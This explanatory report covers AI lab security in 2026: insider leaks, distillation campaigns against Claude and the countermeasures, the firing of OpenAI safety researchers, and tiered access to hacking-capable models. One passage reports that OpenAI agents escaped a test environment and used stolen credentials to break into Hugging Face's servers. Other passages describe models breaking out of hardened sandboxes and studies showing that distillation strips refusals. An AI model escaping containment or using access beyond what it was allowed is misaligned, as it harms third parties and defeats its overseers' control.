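In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which draws on New York Times reporting. The intruder reportedly took details about the design of OpenAI's products, but no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. It is only partly reassuring that no algorithms were stolen, because engineers can explain a method in a discussion without including its code.

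In the second case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

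Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that the prosecution was turning workplace rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

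Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. The court sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

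The case is good evidence that a theft can take little skill, though it is weak evidence of Chinese state espionage. The judge called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding moved thousands of pages out of one of the world's richest technology companies over about a year. His sentence is unlikely to deter someone who hopes to found a valuable company or has a foreign government's protection.

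At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally gave away the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool, by including an internal debugging file in an update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that the file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code, with nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak involved no sensitive customer data. It removed the package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

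The leaked code was for Claude Code, the program around the model, and contained no weights. It showed how Anthropic gets a model to plan and carry out long programming tasks, and it revealed features that the company had not released. Outside developers had already worked out parts of the tool, so Axios judged that competitors gained most from seeing Anthropic's plans. It was the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year.

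All three leaks involved written material, which companies can protect at moderate cost. They can check releases automatically, limit who reads internal discussions, and use software that blocks or reports large transfers to private accounts. But the public record is probably skewed towards leaks of written material, because copying a file leaves traces that investigators can find and explaining a method in conversation leaves almost none.

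### Spy-catchers on the payroll

This weakness helps explain why AI companies have been hiring people from intelligence agencies, who have experience recruiting and catching informants. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta houses its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

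The companies have some grounds for concern. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. Companies have an interest in listing every possible risk before they sell shares, so the warning doesn't show how often this happens. Among the recent cases, Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which is closer to the kind of spying that matters most for insights.

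Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services approach their targets and can teach staff to recognise an approach. They also come from organisations where secrecy is normal and employees expect to be monitored. Researchers may accept those conditions for a small group with access to the most valuable methods, but a company that applies them to everyone may lose people who have offers from less restrictive employers.

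### What colleagues and outsiders no longer learn

Compartments make research less efficient because progress often comes from combining ideas. A specialist in training data may have the answer to the chip team's problem, but neither will find out if they can't discuss it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working across top compartments particularly difficult for this reason. They also value knowledge of what does not work. If a team has to hide its failed experiments from colleagues, others may spend weeks and a great deal of computing power repeating them.

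The strict personnel rules of the upper levels would burden foreign-born staff most. An employee with parents abroad has more trips to justify and more relationships to report, and normally only US citizens can get American security clearances. Cases like that of Ding, a Chinese national, can also make colleagues from the same country look suspect. Yet nationality would have been a poor predictor of the known leaks. The intruder at OpenAI apparently had no government ties, and Anthropic's leak was a mistake. Even in Ding's case, the evidence pointed more clearly to a private business than to work for a government. Software that flags unusual copying by any employee addresses the actual risk and does less to drive away skilled immigrants.

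Secrecy also reduces publication. The inventors of the transformer and RLHF published their work, and researchers elsewhere improved on both. If a company had kept either method secret, it would have gained a lead but lost most of that outside help. A company should therefore consider how long an insight will stay valuable when deciding how closely to guard it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before they become outdated or someone else discovers them. A long publication review of such an insight would delay useful science after the secret had lost its value.

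### Safety oversight and the OpenAI dismissals

Outside experts can't check a company's safety claims without information about its models, and some of that information may be commercially or militarily valuable. This conflict became public on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

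In July, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what they had shared.

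Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

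The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not describing the information. But without a description, other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, so cautious people will say less than the rules allow.

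Under the definition of theft that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, an insider with legitimate access still acts without authorisation if the information goes to someone the company has not approved. METR had OpenAI's approval to investigate, but that doesn't establish which details its investigators could receive, or from whom. A company can settle these points in writing before an outside investigation begins, and give staff someone independent to ask when they are unsure. Protection for whistleblowers is part of ISL2, well below the levels at which secrecy starts to change how a company works, so a developer can't plausibly argue that it is too burdensome to provide.

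## Can rivals copy a model just by using it?

A company can learn a great deal from a rival's model without stealing any files, because it can use every answer as a worked example for training its own model. This is called distillation, and developers refer to the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student.

### From answers to a new model

The developer first chooses tasks, such as programming problems that its own model often gets wrong. It sends these to the teacher and throws out the bad answers. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights until the student tends to produce similar answers. The student needs no further contact with the teacher, so the developer can reuse one expensive answer many times.

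AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

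A student often learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answers, because training on the intermediate steps can teach it how to approach a problem as well as what the solution looks like. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in later training.

In the original, more exact form of distillation, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Commercial APIs do not reveal these probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning material written by a model. He considers synthetic data arguably the most useful everyday method for improving models.

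Much distillation is routine. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. They also use it to merge several specialised models into one and to restore skills that a model lost in later training, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, compares distillation to the Western practice of paying human experts to write out their solutions. Zyphra prefers distillation because it is much cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

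Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that ignores these terms breaks a contract. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, whether it also steals a trade secret is a new legal question, and laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better if it used fraudulent accounts. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is therefore mainly about how the Chinese companies got the outputs. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it blurs the difference between distillation itself and improper ways of getting the outputs.

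### What the student learns

The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into several smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on three tests. Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
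| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student model kept most of its teacher's score on the easier mathematics test, but only about a third on the harder one and less than half on science. A small student can learn a narrow skill, but broad ability needs a larger model. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and may do better on popular tests than in general use.

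The White House took a similar view in an April 2026 memorandum on Chinese distillation. It said distilled models did not match the original's full performance, though they could appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. A distilled model can even outperform the original when its developer adds good training of its own. Lambert believes this happened within Anthropic, where a mid-sized Claude model for a time outperformed the larger one it had probably learned from.

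In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert reports that developers of open models have struggled to train their models on answers from the strongest models, and that answers from a smaller model often work better. A rival that gets millions of answers from the best model available still has to find out which ones improve its own model.

### Three campaigns against Claude

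Anthropic announced in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What Anthropic says linked the campaign to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Records of requests that led to particular researchers |
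| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and image recognition | Records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Records, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before it ended, and released a new Claude model while it was running. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. This shift is hard to explain as ordinary use by unconnected customers.

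Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. That month, OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security. The three accounts support each other to some extent, although all three companies compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic also used its announcement to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported.

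Lambert thought the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. His team's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion at the stage of training where such examples are most useful. DeepSeek, the best-known company on Anthropic's list, had by far the smallest campaign, and Lambert thought its 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model.

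### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made much broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". With that wording, the agencies stopped short of accusing Beijing of directing the campaigns, as The Next Web noted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

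The agencies listed the American models that companies had used and the skills they had sought. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. Their most important claim was that distillation was "the critical core" of the companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support because scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, not how much its models improved.

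Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't become public until August of that year, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, though not within the period given. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3. These problems are a reason to be careful with the claims about particular models, but they don't refute the charge that the companies extracted data on a large scale.

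The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. Its foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory contained no evidence. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported.

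China has a point about double standards. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Critics also note that American companies trained their own models on material from the internet, often without asking its owners. But anyone may download an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic's complaint concerned false accounts and a service it does not sell in China. The ministries defended distillation in general and did not address those specifics. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials went slightly further in private talks in Chengdu in July, saying they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but making no concrete commitments.

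### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and none gave figures.

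Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to estimate the gain. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold gap. It compared several examples:

- On the science test, the students of DeepSeek-R1 matched other models that had used several times as much computing in pre-training. On the easier mathematics test, the saving was a hundredfold or more.
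- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it cannot account for more than that saving.
- OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

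Epoch AI concluded that distillation could reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold unless the developer wanted only a narrow skill. If distillation made computing power go four times as far, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had four-tenths, a big improvement that would still leave it well behind. Epoch AI called its evidence patchy, and its examples measure different things, such as training data in one case and model size in another.

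Developers who doubt that distillation is decisive point to the training that follows it. The Zyphra essay describes distilled data as a starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. The largest gains come from this stage, which requires the developer's own engineering and a lot of computing power. DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason this way without starting examples, though less efficiently. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers put more into reinforcement learning.

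Distillation can make a rival's later training more productive, though it doesn't replace that training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that models trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than models trained with either method alone. Their tests of the combination covered only small models with up to 3 billion weights, but the result suggests that the two sides of the argument disagree less than they seem to.

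The best recent evidence comes from Z.AI, which fell behind schedule on its next flagship model after American companies strengthened their defences. It had planned to release the model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. That suggests Z.AI had been relying to some extent on the outputs of American models. But in the same month it released GLM-5.4, built on one of its existing models, and said it matched models about three or four times its size. New American limits on computing power also threatened to delay GLM-5.5 further, so the final delay will not show how much the safeguards contributed.

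Most of this evidence supports the view that distillation is one factor among several. Distillation seems to save rivals months of work and a good deal of computing power, especially when they enter a field where American models are far ahead. The official's stronger claim could still be true of a particular company. Testing it would require training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, which only the companies themselves can do.

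A developer that relies on distillation depends on others for breakthroughs. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that too much distillation could stifle original work in China.

### A copy can lose the safeguards

A distilled copy, like a stolen one, lacks the original company's safeguard classifiers. It may also lack the original model's trained refusals, because a developer who asks that model only about programming and mathematics will collect few examples of them. Three studies from 2026 suggest that the problem goes beyond missing examples.

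*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined student models that already refused dangerous requests. Across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made the students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. A developer could therefore weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, without using any dangerous material.

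Copying the refusals may not help either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to help student models resist jailbreaks in many languages by training them on a teacher's safe answers, but the students became less safe. One suggested reason is that the training material was harmless but close to dangerous subjects, and earlier research had linked such borderline examples to weaker safeguards.

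*DART* (2026) looked at questions about differences between groups of people and found that a student model learned to reason better but did not learn the unstated limits that kept its teacher's answers safe. Further training to find and repair harmful answers made the student more accurate and less toxic than it was at the start. A developer can therefore restore safeguards if it is willing to make the effort.

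None of these experiments used the large models at the centre of the dispute, so they do not show that those models are unsafe. The danger of a copy also depends on what its developer collected from the original model. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which are useful for cyberattacks, but Anthropic did not report attempts to extract knowledge about biological weapons. The risk is greatest when a developer copies a dual-use skill, adds no safeguards and releases the model with open weights.

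### Who pays for the countermeasures?

A request from a rival trying to copy a model can look identical to one from an ordinary customer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as repetitive requests, shared payment methods and new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

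*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes stronger measures against copying that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. The company said that its new detection system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of cases. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that screened 10 million honest accounts would still flag 10,000 of them. Anthropic responds to suspected copying by reducing how much an account can use, closing accounts and charging for some requests even when they return nothing usable, so an honest customer flagged by mistake could lose service and money. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures could disrupt legitimate users, and that it had lost revenue and spent heavily on engineering.

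The company also reported that the measures cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. These are its own figures, but the reported delay at Z.AI is some independent evidence that American defences have begun to work.

**Identity checks and regional limits** keep some would-be copiers from opening accounts. Anthropic has stricter checks for students, start-ups and security researchers, and it refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The sales ban also shuts out everyone in China with a harmless use for Claude, and the people behind the three campaigns still got access through resellers.

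**Hiding the reasoning** makes a model's outputs less useful for training. Most leading companies now show customers only a summary of it. Google first showed the full reasoning of its Gemini models, then withdrew it, probably for this reason, after researchers had begun to build on it. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for users to check how a model reached its answer. Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries give weaker protection than they appear to, because a capable copier can make up much of the difference in later training. A company could hold back more, but that would also hurt legitimate users, such as a mathematician who needs every step of a proof.

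On its newest models, Anthropic has also stopped letting software developers edit the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning, as its *Preserved thinking* explains. Anthropic concedes that such editing has legitimate uses, and offers other ways to do some of the same things.

**Altering the answers** is the most troubling countermeasure. NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to change their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier benefits less. The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Three months before the agencies gave this advice, in June 2026, Anthropic apologised for doing something similar with Claude Fable 5, after researchers complained that hidden changes could spoil their evaluations. It said it would instead openly pass such requests to an older model.

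The technical case for it is also weak. Javaheri and colleagues tested a method that deliberately makes a teacher model's answers less useful for training a student model. At low and moderate strengths, the method had almost no effect once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. Even at low strength, it reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which they thought was probably more than a company could accept in a product.

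**Sharing intelligence** addresses a weakness in all these defences: a copier blocked by one company can go to another. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to other developers, cloud providers and authorities. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes similar cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and sees the wider American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress. Customers could lose access to several services because of one company's mistake, so companies that share suspicions also need a shared way to correct them.

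Lambert doubts that any combination of these measures can stop distillation while companies sell access through an API. Companies could offer their best models only inside their own apps, but he does not expect a leading company to give up a product as basic as the API soon, because other businesses build their software on it. Epoch AI mentions a narrower option, which is for a company to keep its most powerful models for itself or for selected customers. Rivals would then have only weaker models to learn from, but everyone else who was not selected would also be limited to those models.

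## Who should get the strongest dual-use models, and when?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve some of their models' abilities for selected customers. Both companies did this mainly to keep strong hacking tools from attackers while defenders use them, though restricting a model also gives rivals fewer answers to copy.

A developer that sets up an access tier checks each applicant's identity and asks for evidence of their work, such as a professional certificate. It then relaxes its safeguards for that work only, and keeps records so that it can investigate misuse and withdraw access. Later it can admit more people to the tier or move an ability to a less restricted tier.

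### Two proposals for dividing up access

Differential access, a 2025 proposal for cybersecurity, starts with the defenders. It criticises developers for asking how an attacker could misuse an ability but not which defenders could use it safely. If a developer refuses everyone access, attackers may still get a similar ability from an open-weight model or by theft, leaving defenders behind. The proposal has three options.

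| Option | Suitable for | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Early access and funding for many start-ups that protect critical infrastructure | Attackers can use the tool too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Exploit-writing tools for many identified and monitored security researchers | Complicated to run, and fewer defenders adopt it |
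| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities | A government or developer runs the model itself and tests other organisations' defences for them | Very few defenders use the model directly |

The choice depends on the model, how many others rely on each defender, and whether that defender can keep a powerful tool secure. A small water utility, for example, may be vital to a town but have nobody who could guard such a tool, so it may be better off if a trusted outside team runs the model on its behalf. Some defenders benefit even under the strictest option.

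Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers for all AI systems. The "Learning" tier consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download. The "Exploration" tier is for research and development, with identified users and recorded use. The "Frontier" tier is open only to vetted organisations, with full records and no public weights. A regulator would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any one score indicates. A modestly capable agent that can acquire resources and start other agents could therefore end up in the Frontier tier.

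The two proposals differ in who decides. Differential access is a guide for developers, while Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or a standards body to set the tiers, because nobody independent checks a developer that classifies its own products. Independent classification is an advantage, but Toh and Jain assign each whole system to one tier, which suits general-purpose models badly. Taken literally, their scheme would stop the public from using any frontier model, even to draft a letter. In practice, developers have kept one model and varied its safeguards by user, which is closer to differential access.

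### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. The model had found thousands of zero-days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software. A developer therefore can't easily build a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

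Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. According to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's technical documentation, classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. Anthropic therefore relied on its choice of partners and its ability to notice misuse afterwards.

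Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people, and expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

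In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed course, less than three months after it had judged the model too disruptive for all but a few organisations. The release is consistent with the announcement if Anthropic lacked only precise safeguards, since Fable 5's filters block much legitimate security work along with the dangerous kind.

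Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this split between public Fable and restricted Mythos models since then, except while the US government suspended access to both models.

In August Anthropic added a way for customers to use the model's work without direct access to the model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can give the model their own instructions. A security product can instead run Mythos in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask the model for an attack. This seems the most promising way to reach organisations that could never pass strict vetting,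 though it suits routine jobs such as scanning code better than open-ended research.

### Who can use Mythos 5.2 today

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and its older verification scheme for security professionals into one programme with three tiers in October 2026. These tiers now govern the use of Claude Mythos 5.2 for security work. Biologists apply through a separate programme, and approval in one field does not loosen the safeguards in the other.

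The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* at the start of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
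| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | Also a record of professional testing | Also authority to test such systems |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None, since the US government takes part in each review |

Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Applicants must protect their accounts, and for the two upper tiers this includes background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and login methods that resist phishing. An approved company may use the model only on its own systems unless it gets separate permission to serve clients.

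The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

By default, Anthropic keeps records of each user's Mythos sessions for 30 days because it needs them to detect customers who pass the vetting and then misuse the model. But a defender's sessions may describe unfixed flaws in its systems, so the records would be very useful to a spy. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on infrastructure they control, with automated checks running there, but until then security teams have to trust Anthropic with it.

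### How OpenAI released a model it rates "Critical"

OpenAI admitted individuals earlier. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with three levels of access, for ordinary users, users who had verified their identity, and invited researchers, who got the most permissive settings (Machine Herald, 2026). TestingCatalog reported that the company opened the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams in April. They received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can help examine a program without its source code. Glasswing then had about 50 organisations.

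OpenAI has since released cyber versions of later models, which it now offers through a programme called Daybreak. They differ from the standard versions mainly in which requests they accept. On a test of reproducing known flaws, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, only slightly above the standard GPT-5.5's 81.8%, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). When GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across all the leading models.

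GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. Under its internal rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

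OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It then released Astra broadly on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). But at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with Daybreak customers to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that this could include tasks unrelated to security.

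Anthropic and OpenAI now both give the public a version of a model with safeguards and give vetted users more of its hacking skill. Anthropic gave defenders about two months of exclusive access to Mythos-level abilities before releasing Fable 5. OpenAI gave most defenders no such period with Astra, so its approach depends much more on the public model's safeguards. Ordinary customers benefited from OpenAI's choice because they didn't have to wait months for a better model over hacking skills that most of them would never use.

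### How strong are the restricted abilities?

The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. It was only in April that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

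GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. That cost would deter almost nobody, including the lone actors and small criminal groups that have never had such skills.

No security team was watching the network during the test, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the cyber safeguards, which are on in the public version and partly on for vetted customers. The result therefore probably overstates what even a vetted customer can do.

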